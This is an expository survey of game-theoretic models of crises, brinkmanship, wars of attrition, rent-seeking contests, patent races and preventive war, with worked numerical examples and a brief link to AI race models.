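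Ellsberg thought that American missiles at fixed, unprotected sites in Europe would have the opposite effect. Soviet forces could easily destroy them, so they would add little to the damage the Soviet Union would suffer in retaliation if it struck first, but they would make an American first strike far more damaging. The Soviet Union would then need less evidence that an American attack was coming before it struck. Ellsberg called the method at most "a machine for asking useful questions" and did not claim that it could settle questions like this one.

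### Threats that leave something to chance

A threat is hard to believe if carrying it out would hurt the person who makes it. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, the printed text of one of the 1959 lectures, listed four ways to make such a threat believable. The threatener can bind himself irrevocably, put up something he will forfeit if he backs down, make the victim unsure what would be rational, or appear irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler had done by actually being irrational.

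These remedies look weak when the threat is nuclear war against a rival that can retaliate. No government would willingly destroy itself over Berlin or Cuba, and its rival knows this. Thomas Schelling answered that a government can instead threaten to do something that might lead to nuclear war by accident, through a false alarm, a local commander's decision or a misread signal.

History News Network's *Nuclear Deterrence and Things Left to Chance* retells Thomas Schelling's illustration of two quarrelling climbers roped together beside a crevasse. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die. But either can move closer to the edge, where one of them might slip. Whoever is less willing to bear that danger will give in.

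The same payoffs show why this works. With W = 10, L = 0 and D = -100, a government that deliberately started a nuclear war would lose 100 when it could have conceded and lost nothing. Suppose instead that mobilising its army carries a 5% risk of accidental war, and that the rival will concede if no accident happens. Mobilising then has an expected payoff of 0.95 × 10 - 0.05 × 100 = 4.5, compared with 0 for conceding. But the danger has to be real, because rivals would expect leaders who kept complete control of events to stop in time.

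*Perfect Deterrence Theory* makes the broader complaint that the classic theory needs the same players to be rational when a threat deters them and irrational when they threaten mutual destruction. Schelling's threat avoids much of this difficulty because nobody has to choose destruction. But a state must still find each step towards the edge worth taking, and Schelling did not work out when it would.

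### Powell's brinkmanship model

In *Crisis Bargaining, Escalation, and MAD* (1987), the political scientist Robert Powell gave critical risk a firmer basis by modelling a crisis in which states do not fully know each other's payoffs. His *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense* (2003) sets out a simpler version, in which he calls critical risk "resolve".

1. A crisis becomes more dangerous the longer it lasts. The probability that it has gone out of control by time t is p(t), which neither state can change.
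2. Each state knows its own critical risk but has only a range of possible values for its rival's.
3. Each state decides how high it will let the risk rise before it quits.
4. The state with the lower limit quits first and the other wins, unless disaster has already happened. Both have then run the risk at which the loser quit.

Powell compares this to an auction in which the highest bidder wins but everybody pays the second-highest bid. The states bid amounts of risk rather than money.

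If both states know which of them has the higher critical risk, the state with the lower one concedes at the start. It knows that its rival would outlast it, so if it escalated, it would run a risk and still lose. Crises therefore happen only when each side thinks it may be the more resolute.

Suppose each state thinks it equally likely that its rival's critical risk is above or below 10%. In Powell's model, a state whose own critical risk is 10% then plans to quit when the danger reaches about 2.5%. It stops well short of 10% because holding out longer makes winning more likely but not certain. On average, the state runs a risk of about 1.5%, because its rival often quits first.

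A state with a critical risk of 50% plans to hold out until the total risk of disaster reaches 50%, and on average runs a risk of about one in eight. A state with a critical risk of 70% plans to hold out until the total reaches about 91%. Planning to go past 70% is rational because the state expects its rival to quit long before the total reaches 91%. If the rival is still there when the total passes 70%, both have survived the danger so far, and the state only has to decide whether a little more risk is worth another chance of winning.

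Reputation matters as well as critical risk, so the more resolute state does not always win. Suppose everyone thinks the first state's critical risk is equally likely to be above or below 31%, and the second state's is equally likely to be above or below 10%. The second state will then quit earlier because it expects a stubborn opponent. In the model, a first state whose actual critical risk is 11% outlasts a second state whose actual critical risk is 30%.

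Disaster is most likely when the states are unsure which is more resolute. Powell held one state's critical risk at 10% and varied how tough it believed its rival to be. When that state thought its rival very weak or very tough, the chance of disaster was low. The chance was higher in between, because each side had reason to think a little more pressure might make the other concede.

Missile defence can therefore make a nuclear attack more likely. If W = 10, L = 0 and suffering an attack without a defence is worth -100, a defence that prevents half the damage raises a state's critical risk from 9% to 17%, and one that prevents 90% raises it to 50%. Powell considered a confrontation between the United States and a small nuclear state that would clearly be more resolute if the United States had no defence. As American defences improve, it becomes less clear which state is more resolute, and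 the United States pushes harder. The probability of an attack falls below its original level only when the defence is almost flawless. The United States is accepting more danger in return for a better chance of winning, so this can happen even if no official overestimates the defence.

Leaders can practise brinkmanship without being reckless. Powell cites the historian Marc Trachtenberg, who found that senior American officials in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 thought war could come without anyone deciding to start it, accepted some risk of it, and used that risk to put pressure on the Soviet Union. They were very reluctant to go further. *We haven’t got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) models the crisis as a game of Chicken that both sides play over time.

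The weakest assumption is that states can only decide when to stop. Real governments can also make a crisis more or less dangerous, for example by moving troops or changing who is authorized to fire. Faster escalation alone would not alter the result, because states respond by quitting sooner, as Barry Nalebuff showed in 1986. But some choices affect both who would win a conventional war and the risk of a nuclear one. *Conflicts That Leave Something to Chance* models such choices. In that model, two states will fight over something valuable even though neither would deliberately start a nuclear war for it. The forces they have built affect both the fighting and the danger that it escalates.

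### Wars of attrition

A contest can also harm both sides without any risk of sudden disaster. In a war of attrition, both contestants lose resources for as long as they stay in, and whoever stays longer gets the prize. The biologist John Maynard Smith introduced the model in 1974 to explain animals that display at each other until one leaves.

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and each side spends 1 per month to stay in. In the equilibrium where the two sides behave alike, each must be indifferent between quitting now and waiting a little longer. This requires the rival to quit at a rate of 10% per month, so that the expected gain from waiting, 10% of 10, equals the 1 spent. Because either side may quit, the contest ends at a rate of 20% per month and lasts five months on average. Each side therefore spends an average of 5, and together they spend as much as the prize is worth. If the prize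 doubles, they hold out twice as long on average and again spend as much as it is worth.

After four months each side has spent 4, which it cannot recover by quitting. Each faces the same choice as on the first day, so past losses give neither side a reason to stop. In other equilibria, one side quits immediately because it expects the other never to quit. A contestant that can convince its rival that it will never quit therefore gets the prize without spending anything.

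### The dollar auction

In 1971 the economist Martin Shubik described a party game in which an auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder. Bids rise in steps of five cents. The second-highest bidder also pays their bid but gets nothing.

The first bids look profitable, since a bid of 20 cents might win a dollar. If two bidders have reached 95 cents and $1, the one at 95 cents can quit and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and lose only 5 cents if the other then stops. Raising adds 10 cents to what he will pay and might win him a dollar, so it is worth doing if he thinks his rival is more than 10% likely to quit. His rival then faces the same choice. The calculation is the same when the bids have reached $5, although by then both are certain to lose money.

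Shubik reported that an auctioneer could often collect between three and five dollars in total for a dollar bill. He thought a large, lively crowd helped, because people seldom think ahead until at least two of them have bid. The bidders would do best if one person bid five cents and nobody raised the bid, but every bystander would then be tempted to bid ten.

Barry O'Neill found in 1986 that two perfectly rational bidders need not escalate if each has a limited budget, say $2.50, and both know it. He reached this solution by working backwards.

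1. A bid of $2.50 wins because nobody can beat it.
2. A bidder already at $1.55 can raise to $2.50 for another 95 cents, which is less than the dollar he would win. His rival knows that he would do this, so a bid of $1.55 is already enough to make the rival quit.
3. A bidder at 60 cents can raise to $1.55 for another 95 cents, so 60 cents is enough too.

The first bidder should therefore offer 60 cents and the other should stay out. The winner makes 40 cents, and the loser pays nothing.

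This solution is sensitive to small changes in the budgets. The correct opening bid is 95 cents if both bidders have $2.85, but 5 cents if both have $2.90. Each bidder must know the other's budget to within a few cents and trust him to reason in the same way. O'Neill suggested the auction as a model of international escalation, but governments rarely know so precisely how much a rival can spend.

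People in experiments do not behave like O'Neill's bidders. In *Too Much Invested to Quit* (1980), the psychologist Allan Teger reported that bidding often went past the value of the prize. Participants said they at first hoped to make money, but later wanted to recover their losses or beat the other person. Bidding to recover losses is a mistake in the mathematics, because money already spent is gone whatever they do. Bidding to beat the other person need not be a mistake, because if losing to this opponent has become humiliating, the stake has grown during the auction.

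### Leaders who cannot back down

Heads of government may face something similar in public, and it can give them an advantage. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described governments that stir up public opinion until it will not permit concessions, which makes their refusal to concede more believable.

In James Fearon's 1994 model, leaders in a crisis decide at each moment whether to attack, back down or let the crisis continue. A leader who backs down incurs an audience cost, which is the political punishment for making a public threat and not carrying it out. This cost rises as the crisis goes on.

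On the scale used above, with W = 10 and D = -100, suppose that conceding at once is worth 0 and each week of public threats lowers that value by 5. The leader's critical risk rises from 9% at the start to 55% after ten weeks and 100% after twenty, even though the original dispute has not changed. Fearon's model likewise reaches a point after which neither leader will back down and war is certain. Before that point, the leader whose audience costs rise faster is less likely to concede. Fearon expected democracies to have this advantage because voters can remove a leader who bluffs.

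There is some evidence that voters do punish bluffing. In survey experiments that Michael Tomz published in 2007, Americans disapproved more of a president who threatened to use force and then did nothing than of one who stayed out from the start.

Historians have found much less sign of the mechanism in real crises. In a 2012 article, Trachtenberg examined about a dozen confrontations between great powers and found little evidence that audience costs decided any of them. In 2011, Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard had argued that leaders usually keep their threats vague so that they can retreat, and that the public cares more about whether the policy was sensible than about whether it matched an earlier speech.

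Defenders of the theory can reasonably answer, as Kenneth Schultz pointed out in 2001, that leaders who fear punishment for backing down will avoid threats they might have to abandon, so historians should rarely see anyone punished. That makes the theory hard to refute or confirm. Tomz's experiments make it likely that the punishment exists, but they do not show that it has often been severe enough to keep a government from backing down, or that rival governments noticed it.

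### Whether nuclear superiority wins crises

If a larger arsenal would reduce the damage its owner suffers in a nuclear war, it should raise the owner's critical risk and help the owner win crises. Two articles in the same 2013 issue of *International Organization* reached conflicting conclusions about the advantage nuclear weapons give.

Matthew Kroenig studied crises between nuclear-armed states from 1945 to 2001. His data contain 52 observations, made up of 26 pairs of opponents counted once from each side. The state with more warheads achieved its aims in just over half of cases, and the state with fewer did so in about 15%. Kroenig attributed the difference to brinkmanship, arguing that the superior state could accept more risk because it would suffer less in a nuclear war.

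Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann studied more than 200 demands that states backed with military threats between 1918 and 2001. Roughly a fifth of the demands made by nuclear states succeeded, compared with about a third of those made by other states. After controlling for other differences, they found no sign that nuclear weapons made a demand more likely to succeed. They argued that nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing territory and that using them would hurt the attacker too much for the threat to be believable.

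The two results do not directly contradict each other, because Kroenig compared opponents that both had nuclear weapons, whereas most of the targets in Sechser and Fuhrmann's data had none. Their study also covers only attempts to make another state change its behaviour, and nuclear weapons might still deter attacks. Kroenig's sample is small, and the United States was the stronger side in many of the crises, so American wealth, alliances or conventional forces could explain part of the pattern.

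In Powell's model, a state that is clearly less resolute should give way before a crisis begins, so the cases in which superiority mattered most may be missing from both studies' datasets. The crises that did happen would mostly be ones where the balance was unclear. A small effect among them would not prove that superiority is useless, and a large effect could partly reflect which disputes governments chose to start.

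## How the size of the prize drives effort and haste, 1967 to 1989

Rivals in lobbying, business and weapons research compete mostly by spending money and effort, whereas states in a brinkmanship crisis compete by accepting risk. The rival who spends more has a better chance of winning. In 1967 the economist Gordon Tullock argued that the effort firms put into gaining or keeping a monopoly is itself a loss to society. Over the next two decades, economists worked out how much effort a prize of a given size attracts and how much it makes the contestants hurry.

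AI race models draw heavily on this work. For example, Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, divide AI companies' profits using a formula based on Tullock's, and add a disaster that would permanently end those profits. The older patent race models had no such disaster, as Fudenberg and Koh (2026) point out in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, so the worst outcome for a firm in them is to spend a great deal and lose.

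### Effort in Tullock's contest

In the contest that Tullock described in 1980, a contestant's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total effort. Let V be the stake, x one contestant's effort in the same units, and Y the combined effort of its rivals. If W is the value of winning and L the value of losing, so that V = W - L, the contestant's expected payoff is

L + Vx/(x + Y) - x.

One more unit of effort raises the middle term by VY/(x + Y)² and costs 1, so the contestant does best when VY = (x + Y)². If n identical contestants all spend x, then Y is (n - 1)x and the total is nx. Substituting these gives V(n - 1)x = n²x², or

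x = (n - 1)V/n².

With a stake of 100 and L = 0, the results are:

| Contestants | Effort by each | Total effort | Expected gain for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 5 | 16 | 80 | 4 |
| 20 | 4.75 | 95 | 0.25 |

As the number of contestants grows, each puts in less effort, but their combined effort equals a larger share of the prize's value. This effort is wasted because it only shifts the chance of winning from one contestant to another. If two rivals both cut their effort from 25 to 5, each would still win half the time.

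L does not appear in the formula for x, so fear of losing raises effort exactly as much as hope of gain. A government that gets 100 for winning and 0 for losing spends 25 against an identical rival. So does one that gets 0 for winning and loses 100 if defeated, although the first expects to gain 25 overall and the second expects to lose 75. Unlike Tullock's contest, Chicken includes a disastrous outcome. A worse defeat there raised the critical risk by more than an equally large increase in the prize did, because it brought the payoff from conceding closer to the payoff from disaster.

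### When a small lead decides the contest

In Tullock's basic formula, a side that spends 10% more than its rival wins only 52% of the time. The economist Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, compared two ways of making a lead count for more. In the ratio form, the odds of winning are (x₁/x₂)^m, where x₁ and x₂ are the two efforts and m = 1 is the basic contest. In the difference form, only the gap in effort matters, and the first side's chance of winning is

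1/(1 + e^(k(x₂ - x₁))).

A larger m or k makes the same lead more decisive. The next table gives the leader's chance of winning when it is 10 units ahead.

| | 110 against 100 | 1,010 against 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ratio, m = 1** | 52% | 50% |
| **Ratio, m = 20** | 87% | 55% |
| **Difference, k = 0.04** | 60% | 60% |
| **Difference, k = 0.4** | 98% | 98% |

In the ratio form, a lead of fixed size matters less as both sides spend more, whereas in the difference form it matters equally at any level of spending. In the difference form, an extra unit of effort also helps most when the sides are level. Hirshleifer thought this was true of war, where an army gains enormously by growing from slightly smaller than its enemy to slightly larger.

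A more decisive lead also raises spending. Two equal rivals in the ratio form each spend mV/4, so at m = 2 their combined spending equals the value of the prize. Above m = 2, neither can settle on a fixed amount and both have to randomise. In the extreme case, the higher spender always wins. According to *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests*, expected total spending then never exceeds the value of the prize, but with two players actual total spending exceeds it in half of all contests.

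Peace, where neither side makes any effort, can also be an equilibrium in the difference form but never in the ratio form. In the ratio form, each side at peace has a 50% chance of winning, and the smallest effort by one side would raise its chance to 100%, so each has a reason to make that effort. In the difference form, the first unit of effort raises a side's expected winnings by only kV/4. In Hirshleifer's example, k is 0.04 and the stake V is 100, so the first unit of effort adds one unit of winnings and each later unit adds less. Neither side gains by making an effort, so both can stay at zero and expect 50 each. If the stake doubles, the first unit of effort adds two units of winnings, and peace is no longer an equilibrium.

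Hirshleifer also considered rivals with unequal stakes of 400 and 100. In the difference form with k = 0.04, the first side spends about 66 and wins 93% of the time. The second spends nothing and keeps its 7% chance, because competing would take more effort than the added chance of winning is worth. In Tullock's basic contest, which uses the ratio form, the two would spend 64 and 16. The side with the smaller stake would always make some effort, since making none means certain defeat. Hirshleifer expected the difference form to fit conflicts where refuges, poor information and the victor's exhaustion let the loser keep something. The ratio form better fits a state that expects to keep nothing after surrendering, and its rival must expect resistance even when that state's odds are poor.

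### Buying a faster discovery

Effort in these contests affects only who wins, but in a patent race it also brings the discovery forward. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, modelled firms that each pay once, at the start, for a rate of discovery. A rate of 0.5 per year means a firm working alone would need two years on average. If several firms compete, each firm's chance of being first is its share of their combined rate, as in Tullock's contest, and the average wait for the discovery is 1 divided by that combined rate.

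Lee and Wilde (1980) changed one assumption in Loury's model by having firms pay for research each year until one of them makes the discovery. *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers 1985) sets out both models in a common notation, so they can be compared using the same numbers. Suppose the patent is worth 100, money a year from now is worth about 10% less than money today, and a discovery rate of x costs 50x², either once (Loury) or each year (Lee and Wilde).

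| | Loury, 2 firms | Loury, 5 firms | Lee and Wilde, 2 firms | Lee and Wilde, 5 firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Discovery rate of each firm** | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| **Average years to discovery** | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| **Average spending by each firm** | 12 | 8 | 17 | 9 |

When there are more rivals, each firm in Loury's model works more slowly, because it pays in advance for a prize it is now less likely to win. In Lee and Wilde's model, each firm works faster. It speeds up until the cost of a little more speed equals the prize minus what it expects to gain if the race continues. Extra rivals reduce that expected gain, so the firm has more reason to speed up. Its total spending can still fall, as it does here, because the race ends sooner. In both models, a larger prize makes every firm work faster.

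The prize has to include what a firm would lose to a successful rival. In his survey *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, the economist Richard Gilbert defines the incentive to innovate as a firm's profit if it invests in research minus its profit if it does not. Suppose a monopolist earns 100, but each firm would earn 40 if a newcomer patented a substitute. The newcomer stands to gain 40 and the monopolist stands to lose 60, so the monopolist should outbid the newcomer for the patent even if it would never use it. Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument in 1982, and Vickers describes the dispute it started. Jennifer Reinganum replied in 1983 that uncertainty about discovery can reverse the result, because a monopolist keeps earning its profit until someone succeeds and so has less reason to hurry.

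### Level rivals and discouraged laggards

No firm can be ahead in Loury's model or in Lee and Wilde's. Doraszelski (2003) explains that in these models a firm's past research does not affect its current effort. A firm that has worked without success for ten years is in the same position as one that started yesterday.

*Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) models races in which firms can build up a lead. In one of its models, a firm needs a fixed number of research steps to get the patent. In each period it can stop, take one step, or take two steps at more than twice the cost of one. It sees what its rival did only after the period ends.

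Suppose the patent is worth 100, a single step costs 5 and a double step costs 15. A firm with no rival and six steps to go would take single steps and spend 30. Two rival firms that each have six steps to go both take double steps until the end. They finish in half the time but spend 45 each, so their total is three times what the lone firm spends. Each has an even chance at the patent, so its expected gain is only 5.

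Suppose the leader has three steps left and its rival four. If the leader always took single steps, the follower could draw level before the leader noticed. If the leader always took double steps, the follower would quit and the leader would have wasted money. Both therefore randomise: the leader takes a double step 57% of the time, while the follower quits 89% of the time and otherwise takes a double step. A follower two or more steps behind always quits, because even after a double step it would still be behind when the leader responded.

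Doubling the value of the patent makes level rivals sprint with up to 12 steps to go instead of 6, and makes the leader in the example take a double step 82% of the time. It has no effect on a firm two steps behind, which still can't catch up and so gains nothing from more effort, however much it fears defeat.

How far behind a firm must be before it quits depends on how quickly rivals see each other's work. If they see it twice as quickly, the follower might continue only if it is no more than half a step behind. If they see it immediately, any head start is enough to make the follower quit, provided that the race would be unprofitable for both firms if neither left. Quick detection can therefore end a race by making the follower's position hopeless, whereas in the repeated prisoner's dilemma it supported restraint by letting the other side respond.

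Luck can also keep a lagging firm in the race. Fudenberg and colleagues describe a two-stage race, such as research followed by development, in which a less experienced firm may finish the first stage before the leader. It then becomes the favourite, and the former leader may drop out. Without some chance of overtaking the leader, a follower may quit even when it is almost as likely to win.

Harris and Vickers (1985), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Model of a Race*, found that the winner often behaves as if it had no rival. Competition can change its behaviour only in the first stage of the race. Which firm wins depends on how highly each values the prize, how patient it is and how efficiently it makes progress, so a firm with more to lose can win even from behind. When they added uncertainty to the model in *Racing with Uncertainty* (1987), the follower no longer had to give up, but the leader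 still worked harder than the follower, and both worked harder as the gap narrowed.

A laggard can gamble instead of quitting. In *Hail Mary Pass* (2023), a follower that is not too far behind stays in the race because a risky move might let it catch up. If such a move costs 15 and gives a 10% chance of victory, it is worth making when the stake is 200 but not when it is 100. A laggard that dreads defeat may therefore gamble when one that minds losing less would quit. In a 2026 AI race experiment, people who fell behind did take more risks.

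### Moving before the rival does

A contestant can also hurry by adopting a technology before it is ready. Suppose two firms can each adopt a technology that gets cheaper every year. The firm that moves first gains an advantage, and the other follows when it chooses. The table gives the present value of moving first and of moving second, depending on when the first firm moves.

| Year of first move | Payoff to the leader | Payoff to the follower |
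|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 16 |
| 3 | 12 | 18 |
| 4 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 27 | 22 |
| 6 | 33 | 24 |
| 7 | 37 | 26 |
| 8 | 38 | 28 |

A firm that was sure of going first would wait until year 8. But a rival that expects this will move in year 7 and get 37 instead of 28. The first firm would then rather move in year 6, which gives it 33 instead of 26, and so on back to year 4. Neither firm moves in year 3, because following is then worth more than leading. The first move comes when leading and following are worth the same, so neither firm gains from the first-mover advantage that made them hurry.

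If every follower's payoff is reduced by 8, the payoffs from leading and following become equal about two thirds of the way between years 2 and 3, when each is worth about 9. Both firms are more than 10 worse off, even though only one of them follows. If they would have used the years before year 8 to test the technology, they lose most of that testing.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, showed that the threat of preemption equalises the two payoffs in this way when there are two firms, but not in general when there are more. The exception is that both firms can wait and adopt late if moving first brings little enough. Suppose adopting together in year 12 would be worth 40 to each. Neither firm can get more than 38 by moving first, so both can wait. If adopting together were worth only 35, one firm would plan to move in year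 8 and the unravelling would start again.

### Evidence from firms, races and laboratories

In *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Iain Cockburn and Rebecca Henderson looked for patent races in the drug industry, using internal data on individual research programmes at ten large companies. After accounting for scientific developments that affected every company, they found that a company's spending was only weakly related to its rivals' spending. Its existing strengths seemed to matter more. This counts against the idea that research rivals always race, though drug companies may have less reason to race than others, because several can often patent different compounds for the same disease.

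Laboratory experiments on races have had mixed results. Mark Isaac and Stanley Reynolds (1988) found that adding contestants lowered each contestant's research spending but raised the total, as in Loury's model. In Daniel Zizzo's (2002) experiment, based on Harris and Vickers's race with uncertainty, leaders did not reliably invest more than followers. The evidence is therefore stronger for the effect of a larger prize than for predictions about who works hardest at each point in the race.

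Horse racing offers some evidence from outside the laboratory. Lynch (2004), in *The effort effects of prizes in the second half of tournaments*, found that jockeys in Arabian horse races rode the second half faster when dropping a place would cost them more prize money. They also rode faster when their closest competitors were nearer. Both results fit the theory, although a jockey in mid-race, unlike a discouraged firm, cannot easily withdraw to save money.

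In Tullock contests, people usually spend more than the formula predicts. Roman Sheremeta (2013) reviewed 30 experiments and found a median excess of 72%. With two players and a prize of 100, that would mean each player spends 43 instead of 25. The formula would predict 43 if each player valued winning itself at 72, in addition to the prize money. In one of Sheremeta's earlier experiments, about 40% of participants spent money to compete for a prize worth nothing, which suggests that many people value winning for its own sake.

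Overconfidence can also lead players to spend more in total than the prize is worth, as Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2025) show in *Overconfidence in Tullock Contests*. Their overconfident players overestimate how much their effort affects the result. A little overconfidence makes everyone work harder, but too much relative to the number of players makes them work less, presumably because a player who greatly overestimates the effect of his effort thinks he needs less of it. At any level, overconfidence leads more contestants to enter.

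## Attacking before the balance shifts, and whether arms races end in war, 1979 to 2020

A firm that falls behind in a patent race can work harder, gamble or quit. A state that falls behind in an arms race can also attack while it still has a good chance of winning, which is called a preventive attack. Political scientists have tried to explain why a rational government would choose war despite its destructiveness, and to determine whether arms races tend to end in war.

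### Why a settlement should exist

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, starts from the fact that war destroys things both sides want, so both would have done better to agree on the outcome beforehand. He imagines two people dividing $100. They can keep any split they agree on, or each can pay $20 to fight for the whole sum with an even chance of winning. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 - 20 = $30 to each, so both prefer any split that gives each of them more than $30.

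For states, let a line from 0 to 1 represent a disputed territory, with a settlement x giving state A the share x and state B the rest. A would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take everything. War costs the two states c_A and c_B, measured as shares of the territory's value. A then prefers to fight if x is below p - c_A, and B prefers to fight if x is above p + c_B. With p = 0.6, c_A = 0.1 and c_B = 0.15, the line divides into three parts:

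| Share of the territory that A receives | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.50 | A prefers war |
| 0.50 to 0.75 | Both prefer the settlement |
| 0.75 to 1 | B prefers war |

The range of settlements that both sides prefer to war is as wide as their two costs added together, so it exists whenever war is costly. If the territory becomes ten times as valuable and the war does the same damage, the costs as shares of the territory's value fall to 0.01 and 0.015, and the range shrinks to between 0.59 and 0.615. That leaves less room for error, but both sides still prefer some settlements to war, so a high stake cannot by itself explain a war in this model.

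Fearon assumes that leaders do not enjoy gambling with their country's survival and that they can divide the thing in dispute. Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the second assumption matters less than it seems. Two states that both want an indivisible holy site could avoid the damage of war by drawing lots for it, with each state's chance of winning the draw equal to its chance of winning a war. The difficulty is that the loser of the draw might refuse to hand over the site.

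States sometimes miss the range because each knows things the other does not. In the $100 example, no split satisfies both people if their estimated chances of winning add up to more than 140%. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved. But Russia would have dismissed Japanese claims of strength as boasting, and Japan would have spoiled its plan of attack by explaining it.

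Private information does not explain every war, however. Powell points out that Britain went to war in 1939 after becoming more certain about what Hitler wanted and concluding that it was unwilling to give him that.

### The promise a rising power cannot make

A rising power that wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak could promise to keep its demands modest later. But once it is strong, it will gain by demanding more, and nobody can force it to keep the promise. Because of this commitment problem, the declining state may be unable to rely on the promise even if it understands its rival's motives perfectly.

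In Powell's version of the model, two states divide the benefits of a territory every year. The rising state would win a war with probability p this year and p + Δ in every later year. War permanently destroys a fraction d of the territory's value, and the winner keeps the rest.

1. If the declining state attacks now, it can expect (1 - p)(1 - d) per year.
2. If it waits, the most the rising state can give it this year is the whole territory.
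3. From next year, the rising state could get (p + Δ)(1 - d) per year by fighting, so it will not accept less. This leaves the declining state with at most 1 - (p + Δ)(1 - d).
4. A very patient state gives little weight to one good year, so it attacks if (1 - p)(1 - d) is greater than 1 - (p + Δ)(1 - d).

Cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves

Δ(1 - d) > d.

A preventive attack therefore benefits the declining state when the shift in power, multiplied by the share of the territory's value that survives a war, exceeds the share that war destroys. If war destroys a fifth of the value, the shift has to be larger than 25 percentage points. In the next table, the declining state has a 70% chance of winning today.

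| | Shift of 20 points | Shift of 40 points |
|---|---|---|
| **Declining state's later chance of winning** | 50% | 30% |
| **Yearly value of attacking now** | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| **Most it can keep each later year if it waits** | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| **Better choice for a very patient state** | Wait | Attack |

Powell's general condition also covers states that are less patient. Let B be the present value of all the benefits the two can divide, δ the weight of next year relative to this one, and M₁(t) and M₂(t) what the rising and declining states can each secure by fighting at time t. Bargaining breaks down when

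δM₁(t+1) - M₁(t) > B - [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

The left side is the growth in what the rising state can secure, and the right side is what the two states save by not fighting. When δ is 0.95, B is 20 and the saving is 4. The 40-point shift raises what the rising state can secure by 5.84, which is more than the saving, so the states cannot make a peaceful deal. The 20-point shift raises it by 2.8, so they still can.

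Fearon stresses that the declining state may expect peace to last and still fear the terms it will have to accept. In 1914 German leaders worried that Russia's growing army would let it push harder in the Balkans and endanger Austria-Hungary, even if Russia never attacked. A Russian promise not to do so would have been too hard to enforce to be worth proposing. Fearon thinks this problem made the Germans more willing to risk war but did not cause the war on its own, since they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would accept Austria's demands on Serbia.

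The same condition covers two other situations. In one, attacking first improves a state's odds, so a state that keeps negotiating gives its rival the chance to strike first. In the other, the states are bargaining over something that is itself a source of power, such as a mountain pass. Finland refused to give Stalin some small islands in 1939 partly because it expected him to use them to press for more. If war destroys a fifth of the value at stake and the states are very patient, war becomes unavoidable only if a state's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks than when it is attacked, or if a concession shifts the odds by about as much. Powell considers it rather implausible that a single concession would shift the odds that much.

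Arming can also lead to war because it is expensive. Suppose a state holds 60% of a territory but has to spend a tenth of that income on deterring its rival, which leaves it with 0.54 per year. If it could attack with a 70% chance of winning and destroy a fifth of the value, it would expect 0.56, and victory would end the need for deterrence. In a 1953 letter that Powell quotes, President Eisenhower wrote that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

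### When the loser cannot recover

In the example with the 40-point shift, the declining state gains 0.44 by accepting the whole territory for one year instead of fighting. In each later year, it gets 0.12 less than it could expect from war. If each year counts 95% as much as the year before, the gain outweighs the loss only if the bad terms last no more than four years. If they last forever, the total loss is about 2.3, more than five times the gain. This comparison slightly understates the risk of war from temporary shifts, because a rival that expects to lose its lead may attack while it is still ahead.

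The danger of war is greater still when the rival is about to gain a decisive advantage. In the ordinary model, the declining state keeps something because its rival would rather share than bear the losses of a war. If the rival will soon be able to win with certainty and without losses, the declining state can expect nothing in later years, whatever the rival promises. Its choice is then between one good year, worth 1, and a war now. With a 70% chance of winning, war is the better choice even if it destroys 90% of the territory's value, because the expected remainder is worth 1.4 over time.

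Repeated play does not help keep the peace either, because a rival who has been eliminated cannot retaliate. Fearon compares the situation to two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back.

A rising state can remedy this by giving up some of its future strength. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, states that gained territory were expected to let their rivals make compensating gains, and Fearon reads this custom as a way of avoiding preventive war. The remedy works only if the source of power can be transferred, and if the transfer is large enough to bring the shift in power below the threshold.

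These models probably predict too many wars, because they assume that governments can foresee power shifts. In *Peaceful Uncertainty*, states instead estimate future shifts from past and present capabilities. Commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer, because a government that is unsure how far it will fall behind has less reason to attack now. Gartzke (1999), in *War Is in the Error Term*, adds that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, so we cannot use them to predict which crisis will end in war.

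### Weapons programmes that a rival cannot see

In the models above, power shifts by itself, as when one economy grows faster than another. But a state decides whether to build a weapon, and a rival can threaten to attack if it does. Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, show that the two stay at peace when the rival can see this decision perfectly. The state knows that its programme would provoke an attack before the weapon was ready, so it does not start one. The risk of war arises when the state may be able to finish a programme in secret.

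A simplified version shows how much depends on detection. Suppose a state gains 40 if it gets the weapon unnoticed, loses 30 if it is attacked, and spends 5 on the programme either way. If its rival attacks only when it has proof, a secret programme is worth trying as long as the chance of detection is below 50%. Above that, the state does not try to build the weapon, and the rival has no reason to attack.

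Now assume that detection is unlikely, and that the rival would lose 40 if the state got the weapon but 10 if it fought a preventive war. Attacking without proof is then worthwhile if the chance of a programme is above 10/40, or 25%. The rival cannot always wait, because the state would then build the weapon. It will not always attack either, because the state would then have no reason to pay for a programme and there would be nothing to prevent. In equilibrium both choose partly at random, and the chance of a hidden programme stays at 25%. Three out of four attacks without proof therefore hit a state that has no programme.

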